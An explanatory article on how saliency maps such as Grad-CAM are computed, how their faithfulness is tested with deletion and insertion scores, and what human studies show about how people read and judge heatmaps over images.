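# How people judge whether saliency maps show what an image classifier used

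## What a saliency map shows and what it means for one to be faithful

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as husky, goldfish or sports car. The label with the highest score is its answer. Classifiers learn from large sets of labelled photographs, the best known being ImageNet, with 1,000 categories. The scores don't show where in the photograph they came from, so a saliency map adds this information as an image-sized grid of numbers, each standing for how much that location mattered to the classifier's output. People usually see the map as a heatmap, a coloured layer over the photograph with the warmest colours where the numbers are highest.

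The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) motivates saliency maps by pointing out that a classifier can give the right answer for the wrong reason. There are many ways to compute a map. Some methods calculate, for each pixel, how sharply the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used only the classifier's inputs and outputs. They hid random parts of the photograph many times and gave high values to the pixels that were visible when the score stayed high. Most studies of how people judge maps, however, used a method called Grad-CAM.

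### How Grad-CAM computes a map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional neural networks. Each convolutional layer in such a network slides small filters across the output of the previous layer. Every filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, because its filters respond to things as complex as object parts and its activation maps still record roughly where those things are. Later layers lose this location information.

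The user first picks a class *c*, say "husky". Write *y^c* for the network's raw score for that class and *A^k* for the activation map of filter *k*. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score at every cell of every activation map, that is, how much the husky score would rise if the activation in that cell rose a little. It then averages the gradient over all *Z* cells of the map, which leaves one weight per filter:

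$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The second step adds up the activation maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets every negative total to zero (the function ReLU does the latter):

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose there were only three filters, for ears, fur and wheels, with weights 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4 for "husky". A cell over the dog's ear with activations 2, 1 and 0 gets 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2. A cell over a parked car with activations 0, 0 and 2 gets −0.8, which becomes 0. Real networks have hundreds of filters, which rarely have such clear meanings, but the arithmetic is the same.

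Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values to keep only the features that support the chosen class, since cells with negative values probably belong to other things in the picture. Without that step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object and located it less accurately.

Grad-CAM produces a coarse blob because its grid is coarse. In VGG and AlexNet, two networks common at the time, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, and software then enlarges the grid to the photograph's size by smooth interpolation. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that maps made on a grid of this size show the part of the hand that matters but cannot separate one finger from the next. The soft, round edge of a Grad-CAM region comes from the interpolation, so a viewer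 who takes it as the outline of what the classifier used is reading too much into it.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, raised a further doubt about class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. Each cell in the last layer draws on a wide area of the photograph, so it is unclear how its value relates to the pixels directly beneath it.

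### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap that highlights the husky's face can look like a good explanation without reflecting what the network computed, so the literature separates two properties. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper is about language software, but its definitions apply equally well to images. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration measure a heatmap's plausibility by how closely the marked region matches one that an expert would mark. Faithfulness, which they call fidelity, concerns only the model.

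A saliency map can be faithful even when most viewers would call it a bad map. Brendel and Bethge built a classifier that scores small patches of a photograph separately and then averages the scores, so a heatmap of the patch scores shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the answer. For "tench", a kind of fish, the patches with the most evidence often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A faithful map of this classifier's answer therefore marks the hands.

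Other network designs also associate tench with people's hands. *Summit* (2019), which presents a tool for inspecting networks, traced the tench class through a standard ImageNet network and found detectors for fingers, hands and people well before the first detectors for fish. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes small edits to photographs that push a classifier towards "tench", some of which added human fingers or faces. Still, hands are one cue among several. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) reports that one model recognised 40 of 40 tench in people's hands and 39 of 40 in a net, but did worse on tench under water.

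A surprising map does not always indicate a fault. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that used the surface and lines of the court to correctly answer a question about a sports photograph, while people had looked at the players.

The opposite failure, a map that looks plausible but misrepresents what the classifier used, is harder to notice because viewers have no obvious reason to doubt it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that this may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences. Improving either plausibility or faithfulness does not reliably improve the other. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested ways of training classifiers to give more sensible explanations and concluded, from experiments with planted shortcuts, that an explanation's plausibility did not indicate how faithful it was.

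Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, use "faithful" in an unusual sense. They blurred or recoloured photographs, assumed that the Grad-CAM map of the clean original was correct, and called a map of the altered copy faithful to the extent that it resembled the original's map. In their leading example, the map for "Fish" on a blurred photograph marks the man in the picture, so it is unfaithful by their measure. But they also grant that this map shows what was important to the network in the blurred image, so it may be entirely faithful in the ordinary sense.

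### The deletion test and its weakness

Petsiuk and colleagues argued that comparing a saliency map with outlines drawn by people cannot establish whether the map is faithful. A classifier may detect cars partly by the road, and a map that correctly marks the road would score worse against a box drawn around the car. They proposed a test that does not involve people. It removes pixels in order from most to least important according to the map, and records the probability of the predicted class as the pixels are removed. If the map marks what the classifier used, the probability drops sharply early on. The deletion score is the area under this probability curve, so lower is better. A companion test, insertion, starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so higher is better.

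In the sign-language study, deletion over 200 test images scored 0.081 in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 in random order. Insertion scored 0.888 and 0.605, respectively. These results suggest that the maps highlighted parts of the image the classifier depended on.

Nobody can remove a pixel from a photograph without putting something in its place, and Petsiuk and colleagues recognized that this is a problem. If an oval region appears on a plain grey canvas, the classifier may score it as a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp edges, but it may remove little information, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They chose to replace deleted pixels with a constant value and to start insertion from a blurred image.

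*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) showed that such choices change which method scores best. The researchers compared four saliency methods on one small network. A method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient scored best when pixels were replaced with the average colour, but SHAP, which is based on game theory, scored best when they were replaced with random colours. The researchers also tested whether the ranking of methods held from one image to the next, using a statistic that equals 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. The highest value they found was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything under 0.65 as unreliable. This matters for studies with people because a participant judges one map of one photograph, not an average over thousands. Tomsett and colleagues presented their results, which came from a single model, as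 proof only that such scores *can* mislead.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same instability with more than 15 methods on a standard ImageNet network, and proved that it does not depend on the complexity of deep networks. In a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products, setting a pixel to zero deletes its product, so methods that rank pixels by weight times value get the best possible score. Adding random noise to a pixel instead shifts the total by an amount that depends only on the weight, so methods that rank by weight score best. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues examined both removed the information and left a picture that still resembled the training photographs. They proposed a new replacement, computed for each network, that achieves a better compromise between these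 two aims.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran the deletion test on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so a patch can be removed more cleanly through attention masking, which excludes it from the computation altogether. Their deletion scores for Grad-CAM and for a random order were as follows.

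| Replacement for the deleted patches | Grad-CAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.347 | 0.355 |
| White | 0.332 | 0.409 |
| Lowest intensity in the image | 0.323 | 0.476 |
| Attention masking | 0.336 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM looks hardly better than chance with black patches, but clearly better with attention masking. This difference comes almost entirely from changes in the random score, since Grad-CAM's own score barely changes from row to row. The black fill was far outside the normal range of intensities, so it probably damaged the prediction wherever it was placed. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test cases, but the lesson about replacements does not depend on its accuracy.

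Some comparisons hold up when the replacement changes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) scored ten methods with a black fill, also tried blur, noise and other replacements, and reported the same trends throughout. A deletion score therefore counts as evidence when the map beats a random order by a wide margin under several replacements, but one method's narrow lead over another under a single replacement is very weak evidence.

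### The question behind a map

Elisha and colleagues' main complaint is that people use saliency maps without settling which question they are using the map to answer. They call "Why husky?" a pointwise question, which is answered by whatever raised the husky score. "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" is a contrastive question, which is answered only by what separates the two breeds. Questions also differ in how broad a category they concern, as "why dog?" and "why husky?" do. Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be of no use in explaining why the picture shows a dog and not a cat.

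Grad-CAM computes a map for one class, whose score is *y^c* in the first formula. Choosing a different class changes the map, although the photograph and the network stay the same. Selvaraju and colleagues demonstrated this with a system that answers questions about pictures. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map highlighted the red lower part for the answer "red" and the yellow cap for "yellow". They also reversed the sign of the gradient, which yields a map of the regions whose removal would make the network *more* confident in the class.

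Ordinary Grad-CAM is pointwise, meaning it explains the score for one class without comparing it to another, and viewers seldom learn this. A viewer who sees a heatmap captioned "husky" may assume it compares huskies with other breeds, and fault the map for omitting something it was never meant to show. Elisha and colleagues argue that such misreadings are likely, but their experiments compared saliency methods on classifiers and didn't measure how often viewers make this mistake.

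### How researchers collect people's reasons

Someone looking at a photograph and its heatmap can judge directly whether the heatmap is plausible, but cannot run a deletion test. Researchers have several ways of recording judgements of plausibility.

The simplest method is a rating. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers pairs of maps from two networks that had both given the correct answer, and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. The workers favoured the network that was more accurate on the task by an average of 1.00 with an older kind of map and 1.27 with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM. Ratings like these are easy to average and compare, but they don't record what the workers were looking for, and two people may give the same number for opposite reasons.

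Asking participants to type a sentence or two explaining their rating partly addresses this problem. These written rationales are easy to collect from hundreds of people online, but because participants write them after giving the rating, they may make the judgement seem more orderly than it was.

In a think-aloud study, participants talk while doing the task, usually with a researcher present. Recordings include hesitations and changes of mind that a typed sentence would leave out. The groups are usually small because the sessions take a long time. Talking may also change how people look at a map.

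Both methods produce text, which researchers usually study with thematic analysis. They read all the answers, attach short labels ("mentions the background", "says the region is too big"), group the labels into recurring themes and check that the themes fit. Often two people label the same answers independently to see whether they agree. Zhang and colleagues used thematic analysis alongside statistical tests in two user studies to learn whether people saw their corrected maps of altered photographs as more truthful and more helpful.

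The themes depend on what the participants were doing. Suppose one person writes "it misses the tail" to defend a low rating, and another writes "it's on the tail, so maybe it thinks this is a fox" while trying to guess the classifier's answer. Both mention the tail, but the first person is comparing the map with the animal, while the second is using the map to work out what the classifier did.

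## What people say aloud when they use saliency maps

In the Debiased-CAM study by Zhang and colleagues, participants knew what each photograph showed and wrote why a heatmap did or didn't represent it well. Their reasons concerned the labelled object, its parts, irrelevant objects, and the width and shape of the marked region. People who need a map to help them work something out also raise other points. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking while they used saliency maps and drawings to read facial expressions and judge skin lesions. Two of the four *SketchXplain* researchers had also worked on Debiased-CAM.

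Participants had to name an expression in one task and decide whether a lesion looked like melanoma in the other. Neither task involved judging faithfulness, and participants commented on each picture according to how much it helped them.

The researchers were also testing SketchXplain, an alternative to saliency maps that explains a classifier's answer with a line drawing. Its makers think saliency maps mark a region without conveying what is in it. For faces, the classifier estimates which facial movements are present, such as a raised inner eyebrow or a dropped jaw, and derives the expression from them. Grad-CAM produces a map for each movement. SketchXplain combines these maps, giving more weight to the movements that matter more to the answer, and uses the result to choose lines from the photograph. Over 1,000 rounds, it then adjusts 24 curved strokes to bring the drawing closer to both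 the photograph and the predicted label, such as "happy".

In that last step, the program deliberately pushes the drawing towards the label. This gives the drawing an advantage in any test of how well a picture conveys the label, but doesn't make it more faithful. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues themselves describe the sketching as a rationalisation that goes beyond what the original classifier computed.

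### Reading facial expressions

For the face study, the team recruited 19 people aged 19 to 25 through a university mailing list and spoke with each one over Zoom for about an hour. Each participant completed nine trials with no time limit. In each trial, the participant saw a picture of a face, named the expression, and said which cues helped and which were hard to read.

The picture could be a plain photograph, a saliency map, or a masked photograph in which only the regions important to the classifier stayed clearly visible. It could also be one of three line drawings: an outline of the main facial features, a sketch by an existing program called CLIPasso, or a SketchXplain sketch. Some trials showed the map or drawing alone, and others laid it over the photograph. Participants could go back to earlier trials to compare.

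People mostly talked about features and what they were doing, such as a smile with teeth showing, wrinkles on a forehead, or a droopy mouth. Some weighed one cue against another. A participant looking at a sad face hesitated between sadness and disgust because of the eyes and eyebrows, but thought the pout was quite prominent. Others couldn't find the words, so they pointed or drew on the picture. One drew a curved line around a mouth to show what disgust looks like.

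Participants could not connect such observations to a saliency map on its own. One saw no "semantics about the face or the expression" in it, and the researchers report that people generally found the maps unhelpful without the photograph. This complaint is hard to dispute, because every expression except neutral in the team's list of facial movements involves the mouth, so a blob over the mouth fits all of them. The lip corners rise in happiness and fall in sadness, the jaw drops in surprise, and the lips tighten in anger.

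The masked photograph restored the missing content. One participant felt sure of an answer because the "curvy mouth" they had relied on was among the highlighted parts. Participants in the Debiased-CAM study checked the map against what they knew about the picture, but this participant used the map to confirm their own reading of it. The agreement may have felt like stronger evidence than it was, because the highlighting shows only that the mouth region mattered to the classifier, not whether its curve did.

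Access to the original material seems to make a large difference to how well people understand saliency maps. In an earlier think-aloud study, *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021), 14 participants listened to speech clips and examined a program's guesses about the speaker's emotion. They had both the clip and its saliency map, and they generally understood the maps, although several had problems with them.

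Line drawings conveyed more than saliency maps alone, but they had faults. The outline left out wrinkles around the cheeks and nose, and made one participant think a face was happy when the photograph looked more surprised. CLIPasso's lines sometimes failed to follow the features. SketchXplain helped one participant notice lines they had missed in the photograph, and another realise that a face was angry, not happy. But it omitted the eyeballs, so participants couldn't tell where the person was looking, and its fainter strokes distracted some of them.

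The paper quotes these remarks, mostly without giving the number of the 19 people who agreed, so they are good evidence that a problem exists but not of how common it is.

### Expressions at a glance

The same team ran a timed online experiment to quantify part of this. They recruited 466 people, of whom 176 passed a screening test on matching expressions to photographs, recognising facial movements and interpreting the visualisations. The results therefore come from people who were already fairly good at the task.

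Each participant completed 72 trials. In each trial, a cross appeared for one second to fix their attention, followed by random lines for a tenth of a second, then the picture, then random lines again. The picture stayed on screen for 33 to 167 milliseconds in the main experiment and for up to 500 in a pilot. Participants then chose one of six expressions and up to three facial movements they had seen. The researchers counted an expression as correct if it matched the classifier's prediction. For the movements, they measured recall, the share of the movements behind the prediction that the participant picked. Someone who picked one of two would score 0.5.

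Saliency maps shown alone did worst on both measures. Longer display times helped people name the expression with every other kind of picture, but not with saliency maps. At 33 milliseconds, the outlines and the SketchXplain sketches did better than the original photographs, which probably contained too much detail to take in so quickly. At longer times, the photographs did better. Masked photographs conveyed the expression better than saliency maps alone, as the think-aloud remarks suggested they would.

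People who saw only a saliency map also strongly tended to answer "neutral", whatever the expression and however long they looked. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues attribute the difference between maps and drawings to vague blobs being less intuitive than clear strokes. The answer sheet may also have contributed. Its table of typical cues for each expression listed "nothing" for "neutral", so participants who recognised nothing may have chosen that answer. The same tendency appeared with plain photographs shown for 33 milliseconds, which people had barely seen.

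Time pressure doesn't explain the whole result. In a separate experiment on privacy, 37 people tried to work out a person's gender, ethnicity and identity from the same kinds of picture with no time limit. They could work out the least from saliency maps shown without the photograph. The researchers count this as a benefit, but it also confirms that these maps show little of the face on their own.

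The experiment measured communication by asking people which expression the picture conveyed, which the researchers distinguish from asking them to predict the classifier's output. Even a perfectly faithful map could fail this test. If the classifier relied on the mouth, a blob over the mouth would be correct but wouldn't show whether the person was happy. Most people who see a heatmap see it on top of a photograph, so the poor scores of bare maps don't carry over to ordinary use.

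### Judging skin lesions

In the skin study, the visualisations did lie on top of the photograph, but a different problem arose. The team recruited ten people aged 23 to 34 without clinical training and taught them the four ABCD warning signs of melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, variation in colour, and a diameter of more than 6 millimetres. After seven to ten practice examples, each participant viewed 15 to 20 lesions, each with one randomly chosen visualisation. For each lesion, they looked for the four signs, decided whether it was melanoma, and explained how they had decided.

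These participants reasoned more slowly and deliberately than those in the face study. One weighed the number of abnormal signs against how severe each one was, and another prioritised colour and size. With plain photographs, one person couldn't call a lesion large or small without a threshold to compare it with, and another couldn't judge symmetry without a clear boundary. Such viewers have good reason to look for an edge in the overlay, but a saliency map has only a soft one. One participant complained that the map was "too blurred" to see the true border.

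The same participant had a more serious problem with the masked photograph. The mask covered parts of the lesion in uneven grey, which looked like variation in colour, one of the four signs of melanoma. The lesion itself might not have had this sign. Both remarks came from one person, so they show only that such misreadings happen.

Other visualisations invited similar mistakes:

- A CLIPasso sketch seemed to cut a lesion in half, and one participant took this as possible asymmetry.
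- Another participant thought that the left part of a lesion looked bad, but saw that the visualisation hadn't marked it.
- A third said that a smooth outline would have changed their judgement of the border.

This third participant preferred SketchXplain because its disconnected lines helped confirm that the border was irregular. The researchers present the remark as a point in their program's favour, but it could equally be a warning, because a drawing made of separate strokes can also have gaps around a smooth border.

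Width and shape also mattered to participants in the Debiased-CAM study, but those participants were judging the heatmap rather than the object. One of them gave a heatmap a lower rating because it was slightly too oblong for a golf ball, but still knew that the ball was round. With a lesion, people were partly trying to learn the shape of its edge, so an error in the overlay could lead them to misjudge the lesion itself. The soft edge of a Grad-CAM region comes from interpolation and is not evidence about a border. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, found that even for familiar objects, showing a map as a heatmap, contour lines or a mask affected whether people thought it fitted the object.

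### Asking why a region matters

People who know a subject well can be dissatisfied even with a map that covers the object correctly. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Participants' knowledge of birds ranged from none to an ornithologist's, and their knowledge of AI ranged from none to that of someone who works with it every day. Each interview lasted about an hour. Two researchers developed the first set of themes from five transcripts, and the whole team then refined it.

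Each participant saw three real identifications by the app. One was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birder might also make, and one was a mistake that no person would make. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they made up the explanations and told the participants that they had. The four kinds were heatmaps, similar training photographs, lists of features with numerical weights, and boxes that matched parts of the bird to parts of other birds. According to a caption, the AI treated the red regions of the heatmap as evidence for its answer.

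Heatmaps drew the most mixed reactions. Some of the 20 participants found them fun, attractive or immediately clear, while two strongly disliked them. Ten criticised them as too coarse or uninformative, and "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark. They would have preferred a heatmap that picked out a few distinctive features, as a birder does when identifying a species. Of the different kinds of explanation, fourteen participants liked the boxes around matching parts best.

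By the standards that participants in the Debiased-CAM study applied, a heatmap that highlights the bird and little else is good because it covers the labelled object and avoids the background. The birders' complaint makes sense because they already knew the picture showed a bird and wanted to know which bird it was and how to tell. Elisha and colleagues would call this a contrastive question. In one of the mistakes from the interviews, Merlin had identified a marsh wren as a house wren. Of the two, only marsh wrens have a white eyebrow, so a map that spreads over the whole bird doesn't help tell them apart.

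One participant noticed that the heatmap hadn't highlighted the eyebrow and concluded that this was how the AI had gone wrong. This was sensible reasoning about a real error, but the researchers had drawn the heatmap by hand. Participants knew about the mock-ups and were probably playing along. Even so, the episode shows how easily someone can use a map to build a convincing account of a classifier's mistake, whether or not the map is faithful. Another participant worried more generally that a persuasive explanation of a wrong identification would harm people who were trying to learn.

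Three participants objected that a heatmap didn't explain why the highlighted parts mattered, a problem that better highlighting would not fix. One of them asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" One of the three knew nothing about AI, one knew the basics and one worked with it, so the objection doesn't depend on technical training. Two of them added that knowing which parts mattered gave them nothing to act on, such as a hint about how to take a better photograph next time.

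People in other fields also want reasons. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) describes software that predicts whether people will think they can tap an element on a phone screen. Four participants found its heatmap confusing or wanted better instructions, while two called it useful. Some asked why certain elements affected the prediction more than others. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons evaluated AI tools for recognising anatomy and gave saliency maps the lowest average score of the techniques they saw. One pointed out that a map shows where the AI is looking but not whether it is confident. Perhaps a highlighted region tells surgeons little because they, like the more experienced birders, are experts in what the picture shows.

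People in these conversations still thought that a heatmap should cover the object and avoid irrelevant things. One Merlin user would trust an identification more if the heatmap showed the AI "looking at the right things", and less if it suggested that some artefact in the photograph had been important. But for many of the birders, meeting these criteria wasn't enough.

Some people can check for themselves what a classifier used if they are free to change the picture. *Explainability via Interactivity?* (2021) describes a phone tool that showed design students class activation maps for photographs they took of their surroundings. At first the students collected impressive or funny predictions. When they got odd results, they guessed that lighting, camera angle or a nearby object was responsible, and tested their guesses by taking several versions of a picture and comparing them. A student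 who moves an object out of the frame is doing a rough version of the deletion test, and can see whether the prediction changes without the object, which a single map can't show.

### Taking a heatmap for a temperature reading

All of these complaints assume that people know what the colours stand for. Conversations recorded in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) suggest that some don't. The study recruited 120 students and staff from a university in Singapore. Half read about an explanation for 15 minutes, and the other half discussed it in a typed chat with a human expert they believed was an AI system. The explanations came from Grad-CAM or from LIME, a method that repeatedly alters patches of a photograph and fits a simple formula to the changes in the classifier's score.

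Several participants thought the Grad-CAM heatmap showed actual heat. They inferred that the classifier recognised animals by their temperature, and asked how anyone could measure heat from a photograph, or why lifeless objects were warmer than their surroundings. One asked whether the system needed a heat sensor. The paper quotes four people about this and doesn't give a total. The word "heatmap" may encourage the mistake. Zhang and colleagues chose the word for their Debiased-CAM surveys because it was more familiar than the technical term, but they also gave participants a tutorial and screening questions. One Merlin user, who had read what the red regions meant, still felt that heatmaps should have something to do with the weather.

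The chats contained 397 questions, which Zhang, Yang and Li sorted by topic.

| Topic | Questions | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| What explanation methods are | 95 | What is the explanation for? |
| How the explanation method works | 91 | Why doesn't it highlight every part of the leopard? |
| Basic ideas in machine learning | 85 | What is a deep learning model? |
| Uses, accuracy and limits of machine learning | 68 | How precise is the classifier? |
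| Other explanations | 42 | What if the picture contains both fish and people? |
| Reading the picture | 16 | What do red and blue mean? |

The researchers take the small number of questions about how to read the picture as a sign that the explanations were fairly easy to understand. The temperature episode is a reason to doubt this, because someone who believes that red means hot has no need to ask what red means. The person who asked about the leopard expected a good explanation to mark the whole animal and wanted to know why this one didn't.

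Before and after the chat or reading session, participants also tried to pick the most accurate of three classifiers. The three gave identical answers on five photographs, so only the explanations could help participants choose. The figures below are the average share of correct choices; guessing would give about 33%.

| Explanation | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Chat | 82% | 92% |
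| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% |
| LIME | Chat | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% |

Talking to an expert helped with both methods, but reading alone made little difference. More surprisingly, people chose well with Grad-CAM before anyone had explained it to them, when they rated their own understanding at only about 4 out of 7. Much of this is because Zhang, Yang and Li deliberately picked photographs for which the better classifier also had the more sensible-looking explanation. In their example, the best classifier's map marks both the head and the body of a Siamese cat, while another classifier's map includes the background. A participant who thought the colours showed body heat could still have chosen correctly by preferring the map that covered the cat.

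Some participants also confused the explanation method with the classifier. One asked whether the model used the explanation method to make its predictions, and another asked whether the classifier used LIME. To anyone who believes this, a map is faithful by definition, because it shows the classifier's own working. But at least one participant had the impression that the classifier and the explanation model were trained separately, and asked how anyone could be sure that both followed the same logic.

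## Too much highlighted or too little

The person who asked about the leopard thought that the explanation marked too little of it. Other people object when a map marks too much, but such remarks can't show which fault bothers people more. Zhao and colleagues, who compared heatmaps with contour lines and masks, ran an experiment that bears on this. They chose Grad-CAM maps that fitted an object badly, drew each map in nine versions and counted how many versions people accepted. People accepted more versions of the maps that spilled over the object than of the maps that covered only a small part of it. The researchers concluded that people accept a map that highlights too much as long as it covers the object.

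### Three measures of overlap

Sorting saliency maps by how they fail to match an object requires two numbers, one for how much of the object the map covers and one for how much it highlights outside the object. Zhao and colleagues took their measures from *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021), a method for sorting large numbers of saliency maps by how well they match regions that people have marked. Each measure compares *G* (for "ground truth"), the set of pixels in the object, with *S*, the set of pixels that the saliency map marks as important. In the formulas, |*G*| is the number of pixels in *G*, *G* ∩ *S* is the set of pixels in both, and *G* ∪ *S* is the set of pixels in at least one.

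$$\text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|} \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}$$

Ground-truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the object that the saliency map marks. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the marked region that lies on the object. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area shared by the marked region and the object by the total area they cover together, so it equals 1 only when they match exactly.

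Boggust and colleagues use combinations of these numbers to describe what a classifier relies on. High ground-truth coverage with low saliency coverage suggests that the classifier used the object and its surroundings, such as a cab and the street. The reverse suggests that it used only part of the object, such as a dog's face. Both readings assume that the map is faithful, because the measures only compare the map with an outline of the object.

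IoU follows from the other two measures:

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{GTC}} + \frac{1}{\text{SC}} - 1$$

IoU stays the same when ground-truth coverage and saliency coverage are swapped, so it cannot show whether a map is too wide or too narrow. For example, say an object fills 4 cells of a 5 × 5 picture. One map marks 16 cells, including all 4 of the object's, and another marks a single cell inside the object. Both maps have an IoU of 0.25.

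| | Wide map | Narrow map |
|---|---|---|
| Cells marked | 16 | 1 |
| Marked cells on the object | 4 | 1 |
| Ground-truth coverage | 4/4 = 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Saliency coverage | 4/16 = 0.25 | 1/1 = 1 |
| IoU | 4/16 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Pearson correlation with the object | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The two maps have the same IoU, but the narrow one has a higher Pearson correlation, the similarity measure used in the Debiased-CAM study. A cell outside both the object and the marked region doesn't affect IoU, but it counts as agreement in the Pearson correlation. The wide map differs from the object in 12 of the 25 cells, and the narrow map in only 3. In a picture of 10 × 10 cells with the same object and maps, the correlations would be 0.47 for the wide map and 0.49 for the narrow one, so the narrow map's lead depends partly on how much of the picture the object fills. The participants in the experiment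 tended to favour wide maps instead.

All of this treats a cell as either marked or unmarked, but a Grad-CAM map has graded values, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a pixel counts as marked. Zhao and colleagues used the midpoint between the lowest and highest value in each map. They accept that the choice can change the numbers a lot, but expect it to matter less for sorting maps into broad groups. Aksoy (2025) reports in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that, on 500 photographs of skin lesions, the average IoU of Grad-CAM maps fell from 0.186 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.127 at 0.5 and 0.067 at 0.7.

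### Nine versions of each map

The photographs came from a part of ImageNet for which people have traced the exact outlines of objects. For each photograph, Zhao and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for the classifier's five highest-scoring labels, plus one for the correct label if the classifier had got the photograph wrong. They then discarded near-duplicates, which left about three maps per photograph. Some of these maps explained a label other than the object's own, so they could miss the outlined object and still be faithful, but the experiment measured only plausibility.

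The researchers then picked three kinds of map:

- Overestimating maps had a ground-truth coverage of at least 0.75 and a saliency coverage of at most 0.25.
- Underestimating maps had these values the other way round.
- Partially overlapping maps scored between 0.35 and 0.65 on both.

They left out over- and underestimating maps with an IoU below 0.05, because people would judge those without hesitation however they were drawn. By the formula above, the IoU of an over- or underestimating map can't exceed 0.25, so even the maps they kept were poor fits. The two maps in the 5 × 5 example would just qualify.

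Ninety people took part, 49 from an online recruitment site and 41 college students. Each person saw only one style of display, with 30 people per style. Each completed 60 trials, 20 for each kind of map. In each trial, participants saw a photograph with the object outlined, next to a 3 × 3 grid of versions of one saliency map in random order. They selected every version they thought captured the object, and could select none.

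The versions differed in how much of the map they showed. A binary mask shows the pixels above a threshold and hides the rest. For the masks, the researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into nine equal intervals and drew a threshold at random from each. The contour displays used the same nine intervals to set the lowest curve, with five evenly spaced curves between that level and the map's maximum. A heatmap version used two cutoffs, with values below the lower one shown in the darkest colour and values above the upper one in the brightest.

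Zhao and colleagues first tried showing one version at a time, but the answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order in which people saw the maps, so they switched to the grid. In other studies that ask people to rate heatmaps one by one, a rating may also depend on which maps came before.

The instructions told participants to consider whether the marked region largely covered the object, was largely limited to it, and covered its most characteristic parts. Before starting, participants had to pass a test with four clear cases. The results therefore show how people weigh these criteria against each other, not which criteria they would bring up themselves.

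The instructions may also have biased the answers toward larger maps, because two of the three criteria reward coverage and only one penalises excess. A map that highlights a whole dog and half the lawn meets both coverage criteria and fails only the one about limits. A small spot on the dog's flank meets only the one about limits. A narrow map would meet two criteria only if it fell on the dog's face.

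### Which misfit people accepted more often

On average, participants accepted 3.59 of the nine versions of an overestimating map and 2.41 of an underestimating one. They also accepted more versions of overestimating maps than of partially overlapping ones. The statistical model behind these averages included each map's IoU, so higher IoU doesn't explain the advantage of overestimating maps. Participants still rejected more than half the versions of an overestimating map on average.

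The leniency was stronger with displays that showed graded values. For overestimating maps, the average number of accepted versions was as follows.

| Display | Versions accepted, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Contour lines | 4.24 |
| Heatmap | 3.90 |
| Binary mask | 2.63 |

On a heatmap, the area around the object is often dim, so a viewer can discount it. A mask shows the same area as if it were as important as the centre. In one example, a participant accepted six heatmap versions of a map for a polar bear, while another accepted only three mask versions of the same map. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the person with the heatmaps ignored the dimmer area around the bear and a dark gap across its waist. In the masks, the gap cut the bear in two.

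What looks like forgiveness may therefore partly be a correct reading of the colours. If the map gives the lawn low values, then according to the map the classifier's answer depended only a little on the lawn, and a viewer who pays little attention to that area is using the heatmap as intended.

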